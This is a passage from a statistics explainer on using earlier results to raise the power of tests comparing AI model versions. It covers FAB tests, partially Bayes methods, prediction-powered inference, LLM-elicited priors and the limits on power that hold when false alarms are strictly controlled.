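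Five new runs are too few to detect such a change reliably. A 5% test for an unusually large sample variance would detect a doubling only about 22% of the time. It is safer to estimate *s*₀² and *d*₀ from the other evaluations in the same release, which all use the new model and setting, just as limma uses genes from a single experiment. This requires repeated runs on many of those evaluations.

### A prior on the noise and none on the effects

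The idea of putting a prior only on the parameters that govern precision, and not on the effects, is older than limma. Morton Brown proposed it in a 1965 thesis supervised by John Tukey, and David Cox named it "partially Bayes" in 1975. Ignatiadis and Sen (2023), in *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions*, worked out its theory for many tests at once. For each hypothesis, they compute the p-value that an ordinary *z*-test would give at each possible variance, then average these p-values, weighting each by how plausible its variance is given the sample variance.

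Limma is the special case with Smyth's chi-squared prior. Ignatiadis and Sen instead estimate the prior's shape from the data, choosing the distribution of true variances that makes the observed sample variances most likely. That flexibility could matter for agents. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the standard deviation across repeats was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the unstable tasks. A prior with a single typical value would describe such a mixture badly.

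They compared the methods on three biological datasets, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with an FDR of 5%:

| Data | Hypotheses | Degrees of freedom | Found by t-test | Found by limma | Found with flexible prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA methylation in immune cells | 439,918 | 4 | 1 | 627 | 969 |
| Gene activity after a leukaemia drug | 48,100 | 11 | 14 | 107 | 92 |
| Proteins in breast tumours | 6,763 | 28 | 74 | 102 | 93 |

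The advantage is very large at 4 degrees of freedom and small at 28, where each sample variance is already fairly accurate. The t-test made only one discovery in the methylation data. That discovery had the second-smallest sample variance of all 439,918, and neither of the other methods confirmed it.

Nobody knows how many of these discoveries are real, so the simulations are better evidence on error rates. With 10,000 hypotheses, equal true variances and 2 degrees of freedom, the t-test had almost no power, while both borrowing methods had about 50%. All three methods kept the FDR below its 10% target. When the true variances took only two values, 1 and 10, limma's prior was wrong and its FDR exceeded the target at 4 degrees of freedom. In a simulation designed to disadvantage pooling, the real effects all had the smallest variances. Pooling inflated the estimates of those variances, and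 the t-test sometimes had more power than the borrowing methods.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for t-test p-values however few hypotheses there are, but for partially Bayes p-values the proof covers only the limit as the number of hypotheses grows. If the variances are fixed rather than random, the FDR result still holds, but the error rate for an individual hypothesis may exceed the test's nominal level. Ignatiadis and Sen give an example with two hypotheses, where the true null has a variance of 1 and the real effect has a variance of 0.5. Even with those variances known, a test of the true null at the 1% level rejects it 2% of the time.

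Ignatiadis and Ma (2025) argue in *Partially Bayes p-values for large scale inference* that this average guarantee is acceptable for screening. They adopt a distinction between "industrialist" p-values, used to sort through thousands of hypotheses before further experiments, and "craftsperson" p-values, used to answer one question decided in advance. A developer choosing which of its 40 evaluations to rerun is screening, although 40 is a small number for a guarantee that relies on many. The average guarantee is harder to defend for a published claim that one behaviour got worse, which calls for a craftsperson p-value.

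### Where there is little noise to learn about

The moderated t would barely help with the 40 evaluations in the running example. For independent yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error depends only on the rate and the number of prompts, so estimating the rate also gives an estimate of the noise. Even if we used a t-test, the threshold with 200 prompts per model would be 1.97 instead of 1.96.

Graded scores have no such formula, and neither do repeated runs of a fixed set of tasks, even if each task is pass or fail. A pass rate of 50% could come from tasks that give the same result on every run or from tasks that each pass half the time. *AgentLens* found a mixture, with 15 of its 32 test cases passing in all five runs, one failing in all five and 16 varying.

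Borrowing can also help when prompts are clustered. If the 200 prompts were ten scenarios with 20 variants each, and both models answered all of them, the developer would have to estimate the noise from ten scenario-level differences, which gives 9 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.26. Earlier evaluations built from similar scenarios could lower the threshold to 2.09 if they contributed another ten degrees of freedom.

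## Tests that use a prior but keep their false-alarm rate

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can divide its false alarms between apparent rises and apparent falls in any proportion. The ordinary two-sided test divides them equally, while a one-sided test puts them all on one side. Hoff (2019), in *Smaller p-values via indirect information*, showed how to use earlier results to choose the best division. He calls this a FAB test, for "frequentist, assisted by Bayes". The prior determines which changes the test detects best, but the false-alarm rate stays at 5% even if the prior is wrong.

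### The most powerful test under a prior

An analyst observes a difference *y* with a known standard error σ and tests the null hypothesis that the true effect θ is zero. Earlier results suggest a normal prior for θ, with mean μ and variance τ². Averaging a test's power over this prior gives the probability that the test will reject if θ comes from the prior. Among tests with a 5% false-alarm rate, the FAB test has the highest average power.

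To find it, note that if θ comes from the prior, *y* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + τ², because the noise adds to the variation in the effects. The average power is simply the probability of rejection under this one distribution. The analyst therefore only has to distinguish it from the distribution under the null hypothesis, which has mean 0 and variance σ². The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of hypothesis testing, solves problems of this kind. The most powerful test rejects when *y* is sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the null, that is, when the ratio of the two densities is large. Apart from a constant, twice the logarithm of that ratio is

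*y*²/σ² − (*y* − μ)²/(σ² + τ²).

Completing the square shows that this quantity increases with |*y* + μσ²/τ²|. So the FAB test rejects when *y* is far from −μσ²/τ², rather than far from zero as in the ordinary test. The analyst sets the cut-off so that the test rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time.

In the running example, σ is three points. Suppose earlier evaluations suggest that the true changes have a mean of three points and a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (a variance of 18). The FAB test then measures distance from −1.5 points. It flags rises of more than 5.0 points and falls of more than 8.0 points, while the ordinary test flags changes of more than 5.9 points in either direction. If the behaviour did not change, the FAB test flags a rise 4.6% of the time and a fall 0.4% of the time.

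The developer's prior only needs to describe nonzero changes, even though many behaviours may not change at all between one model and the next. A normal prior gives no probability to a change of exactly zero, but Hoff shows that adding a lump of probability there leaves the test the same, because it doesn't alter which values of *y* most favour the alternative.

### The FAB p-value

It is convenient to work in standard errors, with *z* = *y*/σ and *b* = 2μσ/τ². The test then rejects when |*z* + *b*/2| is large. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a distance at least as large as the observed one, which Hoff shows is

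*p* = 1 − |Φ(*z* + *b*) − Φ(−*z*)|,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If *b* is zero, this is the ordinary two-sided p-value.

With μ = 3, σ = 3 and τ² = 18, *b* is 2 × 3 × 3/18 = 1. An observed rise of 5.4 points gives *z* = 1.8 and an ordinary p-value of 0.072. The FAB p-value is 1 − (0.9974 − 0.0359), or 0.038, so the rise becomes significant. For a fall of the same size, the ordinary p-value is again 0.072, but the FAB p-value is 0.25.

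The table shows how *b* affects the test in the running example:

| *b* | Flags rises above (points) | Flags falls beyond (points) | Power for a six-point rise | Power for a six-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 59% | 39% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 62% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 64% | 5% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16.9 | 64% | under 0.1% |

As *b* grows, the FAB test approaches the one-sided test, so its power to detect this rise can't exceed 64%. Most of the gain comes while *b* is still small, but the power to detect falls keeps shrinking. Averaged over the example's prior, power increases only from 33% to 36%, partly because the prior includes many changes too small for any test to detect reliably.

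If μ is negative, *b* is too, and the last two columns swap. A developer that has just trained a model to stop making false reports has a legitimate reason to expect an improvement. But with *b* = −1, its test would miss three out of four six-point regressions. The type I error rate would still be exactly 5%, so a regulator who checked only that rate would find nothing wrong.

The value of *b* depends on the prior's variance as well as its mean, so a small average change can produce a very lopsided test. The 40 invented comparisons from the shrinkage example had an average change of one point and an estimated τ² of 4. *b* is then 1.5, so the test flags rises of more than 5.0 points but flags falls only if they exceed 9.5 points. Yet the same prior implies that 31% of the behaviours improved. If the rough estimate of τ² comes out near zero, *b* becomes very large and the test becomes one-sided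 in the direction of the average change.

### Why the prior can be wrong

For any fixed *b*, the FAB p-value is the tail probability of a statistic whose null distribution is known and continuous. The p-value is therefore uniform under the null, so it falls below 0.05, for example, exactly 5% of the time. This holds even if the prior is wrong, because a wrong μ or τ² only changes *b*, and the test is valid for every fixed *b*.

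In practice, the developer estimates *b* from other results, so *b* is random. The p-value is still uniform as long as *b* is independent of *z*. The false-alarm rate is 5% for any particular value of *b*, so it is also 5% when averaged over all values of *b*. The linking model therefore affects only the test's power. The test's validity depends on the sampling model giving the right distribution for *z* when nothing has changed.

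A credible interval does not keep the false-alarm rate fixed. With a prior that has a mean of six points and a standard deviation of three, its false-alarm rate is 22%. A FAB test using the same prior has *b* = 4, a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 64% against a six-point rise.

When the developer has to estimate the standard error from a few runs, Hoff replaces Φ with *F*, the corresponding function for the t-distribution:

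*p* = 1 − |*F*(*t* + *b*) − *F*(−*t*)|.

Here *b* uses a standard error estimated from other data, which keeps *b* independent of *t*. This p-value is exactly uniform under the null, but its power is slightly below the best possible. Hoff recommends it because the optimal version requires difficult numerical integration.

In the agent task with five runs, *t* was 1.94 and the ordinary p-value was 0.12. If other tasks suggest a mean rise of three points, a standard deviation of three and a standard error of 1.5, then *b* is 1 and the FAB p-value is 0.084. The formula works for any continuous null distribution that is symmetric about zero, so a developer could also use it with the moderated t-statistic. That would lower the moderated test's p-value from 0.04 to about 0.025, but a change in the noise could still make the combined test unreliable.

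Estimates from yes-or-no outcomes are only approximately normal. Hoff checked how much this matters by simulating logistic regressions with 30 coefficients, half of them zero. With 200 observations, the FAB test rejected 6% of the true null hypotheses at the 5% level and the ordinary test rejected 7%. With 800 observations, both rates were 5%. The FAB test detected 40% to 44% of the real effects, compared with 29% to 32% for the ordinary test.

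### When the prior and the new result share data

*b* and *z* can be dependent in ways that are easy to overlook, but the damage is limited because the FAB p-value is never less than half the ordinary two-sided one. Suppose *b* is positive. The formula reduces to Φ(−*z*) + Φ(−*z* − *b*) if *z* is above −*b*/2, and to Φ(*z*) + Φ(*z* + *b*) if *z* is below −*b*/2. In both cases, the first term is at least Φ(−|*z*|), which is half the ordinary p-value, and the second term is positive. The same bound holds for negative *b* by symmetry.

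A FAB p-value of 0.05 or less therefore requires an ordinary p-value below 0.10, which occurs 10% of the time when nothing has changed. So dependence can at most double the type I error rate. An analyst could get arbitrarily close to that limit by looking at *z* first and then choosing a huge *b* with the same sign, which amounts to running a one-sided test and choosing the direction after seeing the data.

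A more likely problem for a developer is using the predecessor's score twice. Suppose the prior for the change from the predecessor to the new model comes from the change at the previous release. If the developer uses the same predecessor score to calculate both changes, any chance error in it pushes them in opposite directions. For example, if the predecessor by chance made more false reports than usual when it was tested, it will seem worse than it should relative to the model before it, and the new model will seem better than it should relative to the predecessor. If all three scores are equally precise, the two measured changes have a correlation of −0.5.

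The effect on the error rate depends on the linking model. Suppose the developer expects trends to continue, so it uses the previous observed change as the prior mean and keeps τ² at 18. If the behaviour didn't change at either release, the type I error rate is about 1.5%, so the test is valid but wastes power. If the developer instead expects changes to reverse and uses the previous change with its sign flipped, the rate is about 8%.

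For correlated normal data, Hoff keeps the guarantee exact by building the prior from a combination of results that is uncorrelated with the new difference. Here, the developer can compare the oldest model's score with the average of the two later models' scores. The predecessor's error then no longer makes the two comparisons correlated, and *b* can be any function of the comparison with the oldest model. The method requires knowing the correlations between the scores. If the developer has to estimate them, the guarantee is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the samples grow. A simpler option is to rerun the predecessor and use the fresh results only in the new comparison.

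Reused prompts cause a similar problem. If the developer scores two behaviours on the same responses, an unusually difficult batch of prompts can raise both rates, so the two results are no longer independent. The same can happen across releases when every model answers the same prompts. With 40 evaluations, it is usually easy to exclude the few overlapping ones from each other's priors.

The factor-of-two limit applies only to tests of a single effect. *Tests of Linear Hypotheses using Indirect Information* (McCormack and Hoff, 2022) extends the method to several effects at once, which would suit a behaviour measured in ten languages. The standard F-test is equally sensitive to every pattern of changes with the same overall size. The FAB version gains power for patterns that resemble the prior mean and loses it for others, while keeping an exact type I error rate. But when the prior is extremely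 concentrated, the FAB p-value can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the F-test's. An analyst who let the new data influence the prior could then raise the false-alarm rate far more than twofold.

### What the method gained in a study of schools

Hoff tried the test on reading scores from 684 American high schools, with a median sample of 21 pupils per school. For each school, the null hypothesis was that the average score was 50, the intended national average. He fitted a regression to the other 683 schools, using features such as enrolment, region and whether the school was public or private, and used its prediction as the prior. The FAB p-value was below 0.05 for 316 schools, about 7% more than the 295 schools where the ordinary p-value was below 0.05.

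The FAB p-value was also smaller for 77% of the schools, but this figure overstates the method's advantage. Even when the null is true, a FAB p-value is smaller than the ordinary one more than half the time. Much larger values in the remaining cases offset this.

The gain was larger when Hoff tested whether pupils' socioeconomic status was related to their scores within each school. The FAB test produced 245 p-values below 0.05, compared with 188 from the ordinary test. The relationship was positive in almost every school, so data from the other schools reliably indicated its direction in the school being tested. The FAB test lost most of its power to detect negative relationships, but the ordinary test had detected only one at the 5% level.

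For a developer, the benefit depends on whether behaviours tend to move together from one model to the next. If a release makes most of them slightly worse, the other 39 evaluations help predict the direction of change in the fortieth. If about half get better and half get worse, the average change is near zero and so is *b*, unless a known feature of the evaluations predicts which behaviours will improve.

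### Learning which history is relevant

*Smaller p-values in genomics studies using distilled historical information* (Bryan and Hoff, 2020) develops a way to use such features. Its historical data came from a large public collection of experiments on cancer cells, covering gene activity, mutations, and the effects of deleting or suppressing a gene. Bryan and Hoff condensed these data into 16 numbers for each of 1,209 cell lines and 64 for each of 4,570 genes. Genes with similar numbers tend to behave alike across many kinds of experiment.

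A new experiment then measures many effects, such as how much cells from each line depend on each gene. The linking model is a regression in which the effect θ*ⱼ* has mean **x***ⱼ*·**β** and variance τ², where **x***ⱼ* contains the historical features and **β** their weights. To test effect *j*, the method fits the regression to all the other effects in the new experiment and predicts θ*ⱼ* from its features. The prediction and its uncertainty give the prior mean and variance, which determine *b*. Because the fit excludes the result for effect *j*, *b* is independent of that effect's test statistic. To keep this independence when estimating the variances, Bryan and Hoff split the effects into two random halves and used each half to set the variances for tests in the other.

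The data also determine how much the test relies on the earlier results. The weights **β** have a prior centred on zero, and the method estimates its variance ψ² together with τ². If the features predict the new effects poorly, the estimate of τ² is large compared with that of ψ². The predictions then shrink towards zero, and so does *b*, which makes the FAB test almost the same as the ordinary one.

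Bryan and Hoff simulated 10,000 datasets in which every null hypothesis was true, each with 250 effects and five replicates per effect. The FAB p-values were uniform, like the ordinary ones. They also simulated real effects and varied how much of the variation between them the history could explain, from none to all of it. When the history explained nothing, the FAB and ordinary tests made about the same number of discoveries. In every other case the FAB test made more, and its results approached those of a one-sided test that always used the correct direction.

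Results on real data were less uniform. In a screen of 4,686 drugs on hundreds of cancer cell lines, the FAB test made more discoveries than the ordinary test for 67% of the drugs and at least as many for 80%. It made fewer for the other 20%, though the losses tended to be small. A developer using a valid prior that is right on average should likewise expect to gain power on some evaluations and lose it on others.

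A smaller study tested 127 genes for differences between leukaemia cells with and without mutations in the Ras family of genes. The FAB test yielded 30 discoveries and the ordinary test yielded 23. NRAS, which only the FAB test found, was very likely a real finding because it belongs to the Ras family and had helped define the two groups. It is harder to judge whether the other genes found only by the FAB test are real findings.

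In the most informative case, the FAB test made more discoveries even though the historical features contributed almost nothing. The experiment measured how the importance of 2,865 genes to two cell lines changed when the cells grew without the amino acid serine. The predictions had almost no correlation with the results. Most of the measured differences were positive, and the extra power came from the regression's intercept, which captured that shared direction.

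A developer that tries this on its evaluations should therefore also run the test with an intercept alone. Otherwise it could credit its archive of earlier models for power that came from the other evaluations in the same release. The features could include each behaviour's change at the previous release and whether the latest training targeted that behaviour. With 40 evaluations, though, a regression can estimate the weights of only a few features. Most of Bryan and Hoff's examples had hundreds or thousands of effects.

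### Priors on the grader's errors

Earlier results can also inform a prior on an automated judge's errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for correcting such errors with a small labelled sample, as Arawjo's remedy does. The method makes no assumptions about how accurate the machine's answers are. Suppose a judge finds false reports in 8% of 20,000 responses. People grade 200 responses from the same source, and their rate is one percentage point higher than the judge's on those 200. The corrected estimate is 9%. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the correction, which is based on 200 responses rather than 20,000.

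*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) puts a prior on that correction, centred on zero because a good judge should need little correcting. Its confidence interval for the correction contains every value that a FAB test would not reject. The interval is shorter than the standard one when the observed correction is small and longer when it is moderately large. Its coverage stays at the chosen level whatever the true bias, provided the samples are large enough for the normal approximation to hold.

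The results depend on the shape of the prior. In a simulation with 200 labelled examples, a normal prior gave intervals that grew without limit as the judge's bias increased. A "horseshoe" prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and very heavy tails, gave similar gains for small biases and returned to the standard interval for large ones. On real data about proteins, galaxies and forests, where the machine predictions were good, both priors gave shorter intervals than the standard method. On gene data with badly biased predictions, the normal prior gave much wider intervals, while the horseshoe matched the standard method. In a regression on census data, however, the horseshoe did worse than the standard method for one coefficient until the number of labels grew.

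A normal prior has the same weakness in the FAB p-value, since a strong prior in the wrong direction can make the test miss a large real fall. A prior with heavier tails would protect against this, because sufficiently extreme results in either direction would count as evidence of a change. But Hoff's simple formula would no longer apply, so the analyst would have to compute the cut-offs numerically.

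### Language models as a source of priors

A new kind of evaluation has no earlier results, so a developer might ask a language model to predict them. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) tested how well this works for benchmark accuracy. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few facts about it and some sample questions, and asked what share of the questions the system would answer correctly. On seven public benchmarks, the forecasts explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems. A forecast made without any results was about as accurate as an estimate from four to eight graded answers.

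That is useful when each answer is expensive, but it is small compared with 200 prompts per model. The typical forecast was 13 to 17 percentage points off. If forecasts of a change had errors of 13 points, a predicted rise of three points would give a *b* of only 0.1, and the p-value of 0.072 in the running example would fall to 0.064. Forecasts of the difference between a model and its predecessor might do better, since some errors would cancel, but Shan and colleagues did not test that. They found that on eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, its forecasts ranked systems little better than release dates did. A developer's newest models and evaluations always postdate the forecasting model's training data too.

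Regression coefficients are closer to the effects in a linking model, and the evidence on using language models to set priors for them is mixed. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) used language models' guesses as prior means in regressions with as few as 20 observations. Compared with the best conventional prior, the guesses improved predictions by 2% to 7% on six of 18 outside problems, worsened them by 9% to 57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight.

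An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and models from different companies, so an analyst who treated the answers as independent would get a prior that was far too narrow. The models' own 95% intervals were also unreliable, containing between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem.

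In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, errors like these directly affect the conclusion. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* gives an extreme example from a study of gene activity in yeast.

In that 2026 paper, placing too much trust in an AI-generated prior produced credible intervals that almost never contained the true value. The same prior in a FAB test would reduce power but leave the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a FAB test is a safer way to use a language model's guesses.

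The scale of the prior should come from data, because an overconfident language model supplies a τ² that is too small and so a *b* that is too large. Zou and Liu found that estimating the scale from the data cut the harm from a wrong guess to about a quarter in one stress test. But they used the same data for the scale and the regression, which would break the independence that a FAB test needs. A developer can instead set τ² from the errors in the language model's forecasts for other evaluations, after allowing for noise in the measured changes. The developer also has to record each forecast before the new result is available to anyone or to the language model.

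## How much power borrowing can add when false alarms are strictly controlled

A FAB test never detects a rise more often than the ordinary one-sided test, however strong its prior. This follows from a more general result in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019), which showed that for many common one-sided questions, no method of borrowing can add power while strictly controlling the type I error rate. The result applies directly to safety evaluations, because "Is the new model worse than the old one?" is usually a one-sided question.

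### Why history cannot improve a one-sided test

By the time a developer analyses a new evaluation, the earlier results are fixed. Even if a borrowing rule relies on them more when they agree with the new data and less when they don't, whether it rejects the null hypothesis then depends only on the new data. The rule is therefore equivalent to a list of the new results that lead to rejection, and someone who had never seen the earlier results could apply that list.

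Strict control means that if the null hypothesis is true, the new result falls on the list at most 5% of the time. Many lists meet this condition, some more powerful than others. Suppose 40 patients take a drug and the null hypothesis is that 20% of such patients respond. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful list against a particular alternative contains the results with the highest ratio of probability under that alternative to probability under the null. Each extra responder multiplies this ratio by 1.7 if the alternative is a 30% response rate, and by 4 if it is 50%. Either way, results with more responders rank higher, so the most powerful list is always "this many responders or more".

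A test is uniformly most powerful (UMP) if, among all tests with the same false alarm rate, it has the most power against every alternative. A borrowing rule with that false alarm rate is one of these tests, so it can match the UMP test's power but never exceed it.

UMP tests exist for one-sided questions about yes-or-no outcomes, counts, and normal measurements with a known variance. One also exists for comparing two normal means with a known variance, which closely approximates the running example. In that comparison, the UMP test is the ordinary one-sided test, which has 64% power against a six-point rise. No archive of earlier results can raise that power while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

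History also can't add power for some claims of equivalence, because a UMP test exists for them too. For example, a developer may want to show that a behaviour changed by less than two points in either direction, with the null hypothesis that it changed by at least that much.

### Forty children and forty adults

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the argument with a planned trial of a drug in 40 children. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults (30%) responded to the same drug. The null hypothesis is that at most 20% of children respond. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the chance of 13 or more responders is 4.3% and the chance of 12 or more is 8.8%, so the uniformly most powerful (UMP) test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis at 13 or more. A Bayesian analysis with a vague prior, which rejects when the posterior probability of a rate above 20% exceeds 95%, has the same threshold.

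Statisticians have several ways to bring in the adults:

- A **power prior** counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. With a fraction of one half, the adults count as six responders among 20 patients. The posterior probability then reaches 96.9% when 12 children respond, so the rule rejects at 12.
- An **adaptive power prior** chooses the fraction from the data, taking the value that makes the children's results most probable. It counts the adults in full if between nine and 16 children respond, and it rejects at 11.
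- A **robust mixture prior** combines a prior based on the adults with a vague one, here in equal parts. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to whichever part better predicted the children's results. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' text puts the cut-off at 12, but their table shows a posterior probability of 95.7% at 11, so the rule actually rejects at 11.
- A **hierarchical model** treats the response rates of adults and children, on a log-odds scale, as two draws from one normal distribution and partially pools them. It rejects at 12.
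- **Test-then-pool** is a frequentist method. It first tests whether adults and children respond at different rates, here at the 20% level. If the difference is significant, it analyses the children alone, and otherwise it pools all 80 patients. Pooling happens when between seven and 18 children respond. The pooled test needs 23 responders, of whom the adults supply 12, so the rule rejects at 11.

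The binomial distribution gives the error rate and power of each rule:

| Method | Rejects at | Type I error rate | Power if 30% of children respond | Stricter threshold that moves the cut-off to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% | None needed |
| Power prior, one half | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 97% posterior probability |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 97% posterior probability |
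| Robust mixture prior | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 98% posterior probability |
| Adaptive power prior | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 99% posterior probability |
| Test-then-pool | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 2% significance level |

The borrowing rules have more power only because they reject with fewer responders. An analyst could get the same power and the same false alarm rate without the adult data by choosing 11 or 12 as the cut-off. Once each threshold is tightened to bring the false alarm rate below 5%, every method rejects at 13 responders and has 42% power, whether or not it uses the adult data.

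Adaptive methods are designed to stop borrowing when the two groups disagree, but they don't solve this problem, because many of the false alarms come from samples in which chance has made the children look like the adults. For example, 11 responders out of 40 is compatible with the adults' 30% even if the children's true rate is 20%, and no rule can use the data to identify such samples.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also constructed a deliberately absurd rule that can't be turned into the UMP test by changing its threshold. It uses the adult data only when the two observed response rates are identical. With an earlier trial in which 30 of 100 adults responded and a suitably strict threshold, the rule rejects at 12 responders and at 16 or more, but not at 13, 14 or 15. Its type I error rate is 4.7%, slightly above the UMP test's, but its power against a 30% response rate is only 25%.

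### What a FAB test gains, and its ceiling

FAB tests can add power because they are used for two-sided questions, for which no uniformly most powerful (UMP) test exists. The one-sided test for rises is best at detecting a rise, and the one-sided test for falls is best at detecting a fall, so no single test is best at detecting both.

The ordinary two-sided test is the best of a smaller class, the unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to reject when there is a real effect as when there is none. A FAB test lacks this property. In the running example with *b* = 1, it flags an unchanged behaviour 5% of the time but a behaviour that truly fell by 1.5 points only 2.9% of the time. Its power is below 5% for all true falls smaller than three points.

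Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think tests should be unbiased in practice. If they are right, their conclusion extends to two-sided tests, because borrowing either raises the false-alarm rate or makes the test biased.

A FAB test can have at most the power of the one-sided test. Against a six-point rise in the running example, the ordinary two-sided test would need 268 prompts per model to match the one-sided test's power with 200, so a prior can add at most the equivalent of 34% more data. This maximum gain is smaller when power is higher. To reach 80% power against the same rise, the two-sided test needs about 390 prompts per model and the one-sided test about 310, a difference of 27%.

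The FAB test with *b* = 1 achieves most of the possible gain in power against the six-point rise, equivalent to having 30% more data. Against a six-point fall, it loses as much power as discarding about 59% of the data would. A developer interested only in rises could get the full gain without any earlier results by choosing the one-sided test in advance. A FAB test makes more sense if the developer wants to detect changes in both directions and has good reason to expect one more than the other.

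The moderated t-statistic increases even the one-sided test's power, but its false-alarm rate is 5% only on average over evaluations with different amounts of noise. An analyst who wanted a rate of at most 5% for every possible variance would have to give up the added power.

### Several behaviours at once

The UMP argument is also weaker when a developer tests several behaviours together. Medical statisticians face the same situation in basket trials, which give one treatment to several groups of patients, such as people with different tumours that share a mutation. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, August 2026) proves that no UMP test exists even for two groups with normally distributed outcomes, when the null hypothesis is that the treatment works in neither.

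Their proof compares two alternatives. If the treatment works only in the first group, the best test uses that group alone. If it works equally well in both, the best test pools them. These tests reject in different cases, so no test can be the best against both alternatives. Applied to two evaluations from the running example, each with a standard error of three points, the two tests have the following power at a 5% false-alarm rate:

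| What truly happened | First evaluation alone | Both evaluations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours rose by six points | 64% | 88% |
| Only the first rose by six points | 64% | 41% |
| Only the second rose by six points | 5% | 41% |

Pooling is a good choice if regressions tend to occur together, but a poor one if they are isolated. Its result is also less specific, since rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that at least one behaviour got worse.

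The limit applies again when the developer wants a 5% false-alarm rate for the first behaviour regardless of how the second changed. Suppose the second behaviour rose by six points. The second evaluation will probably show a large rise whether or not the first behaviour changed, so it can't help show which is true. The same holds for any other change in the second behaviour. The second evaluation is informative about the first behaviour only if the developer assumes that the two tend to move together, and the false-alarm rate then depends on that assumption.

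Sauer and colleagues therefore advise against borrowing when a trial needs strict control of false alarms in every group. They also tuned one borrowing design for seven sets of scenarios, with three to 20 groups, using 12 definitions of good performance. Borrowing often helped when the treatment worked in many groups, but it usually also led to more false alarms in the others. In the two largest trials, with nine and 20 groups, the tuning turned borrowing off.

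### When the history counts as data

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' argument treats the earlier data as fixed. They point out that if the earlier and new data are both random and come from the same distribution, pooling them can add power while strictly controlling false alarms, because the earlier data are then part of a larger sample.

This can be realistic for a developer's old model. Suppose the developer has an earlier run of the old model on 200 other prompts, under exactly the same evaluation setting, in addition to the 200 new prompts per model in the running example. Pooling the two runs of the old model reduces the standard error of the difference from 3 points to 2.6. The one-sided test then flags rises above 4.3 points, and its power against a six-point rise increases from 64% to 75%. Even a perfect measurement of the old model would raise the power only to 88%, because the new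 model still has 200 prompts.

Over many repetitions of both runs, the false-alarm rate is 5%. With the earlier run held fixed, the false-alarm rate depends on how that run's result compares with the old model's true rate. If the result matched the true rate exactly, the false-alarm rate for the new comparison is 3.6%. If it was two points too low, making the old model look better than it is, the false-alarm rate is 8.4%. If it was two points too high, the false-alarm rate is 1.3%.

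Statisticians disagree about which of these error rates matters. In *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, Friede and Röver (2026) object to fixing both the earlier results and the true rate behind them, because they think this describes an artificial world in which only the new data vary. They argue that if the true rate is fixed, the earlier results should be as random as the new ones. Fixing the earlier results instead means that only true rates reasonably close to the rate observed in them are plausible.

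That objection is good for a single comparison planned before either run. It is weaker when a developer compares a long series of new models with one archived run. The archived run's error then stays the same while the new data vary, so an unlucky error raises the false-alarm rate for every model in the series.

Averaging over chance variation doesn't remove the error caused by a change in the evaluation setting. Suppose the old model's true rate was three points lower under the earlier setting. Pooling then makes an unchanged new model look 1.5 points worse on average, and the false-alarm rate rises to 14%. With a six-point shift it is 31%, and with larger shifts it approaches 100%. Friede and Röver recommend including such differences in the statistical model, for example by giving the earlier run its own true rate and assuming how far that rate may lie from the current one. This is more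 transparent than adjusting the rejection threshold, but with a single earlier run, there is little data for estimating how large the shift could be.

### Accepting more false alarms on purpose

A developer could also decide that 5% is the wrong target. The UMP test shows the most that any given increase in false alarms can buy. In the running example:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Flags rises above (points) | Power for a six-point rise | Power for a three-point rise |
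|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 | 64% | 26% |
| 7.5% | 4.3 | 71% | 33% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 76% | 39% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 88% | 56% |

None of these gains requires earlier results, but earlier results can help decide where a higher false alarm rate is worthwhile, for example for behaviours that have often got worse in past releases. The choice also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. With a vague prior, rejecting at the 5% level is the best policy for someone who considers a false alarm 19 times as serious as a missed effect. Many safety teams would probably consider the two much closer in seriousness, especially if a flag only leads to a larger rerun.

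*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to borrow with an explicit cap on the false-alarm rate. It considers trials with earlier data on the control group, which for a developer would be the old model. The method builds on the fact that, for any observed control result, a Bayesian rule is equivalent to an ordinary test at some significance level. In the pooled example, if the two runs of the old model agree, the rule is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 7.7% level. The level rises to 22% if the earlier run is four points below the new one, and falls to 1.8% if it is four points above.

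The simpler version of their method follows the Bayesian rule but keeps the level between a chosen floor and cap. With a cap of 10%, the 22% in the example would become 10%, and the false-alarm rate could never exceed 10%, however misleading the earlier run was. The floor limits the loss of power when the earlier run is misleading in the other direction. A second version also returns gradually to the ordinary test as the difference between the two sets of control data grows.

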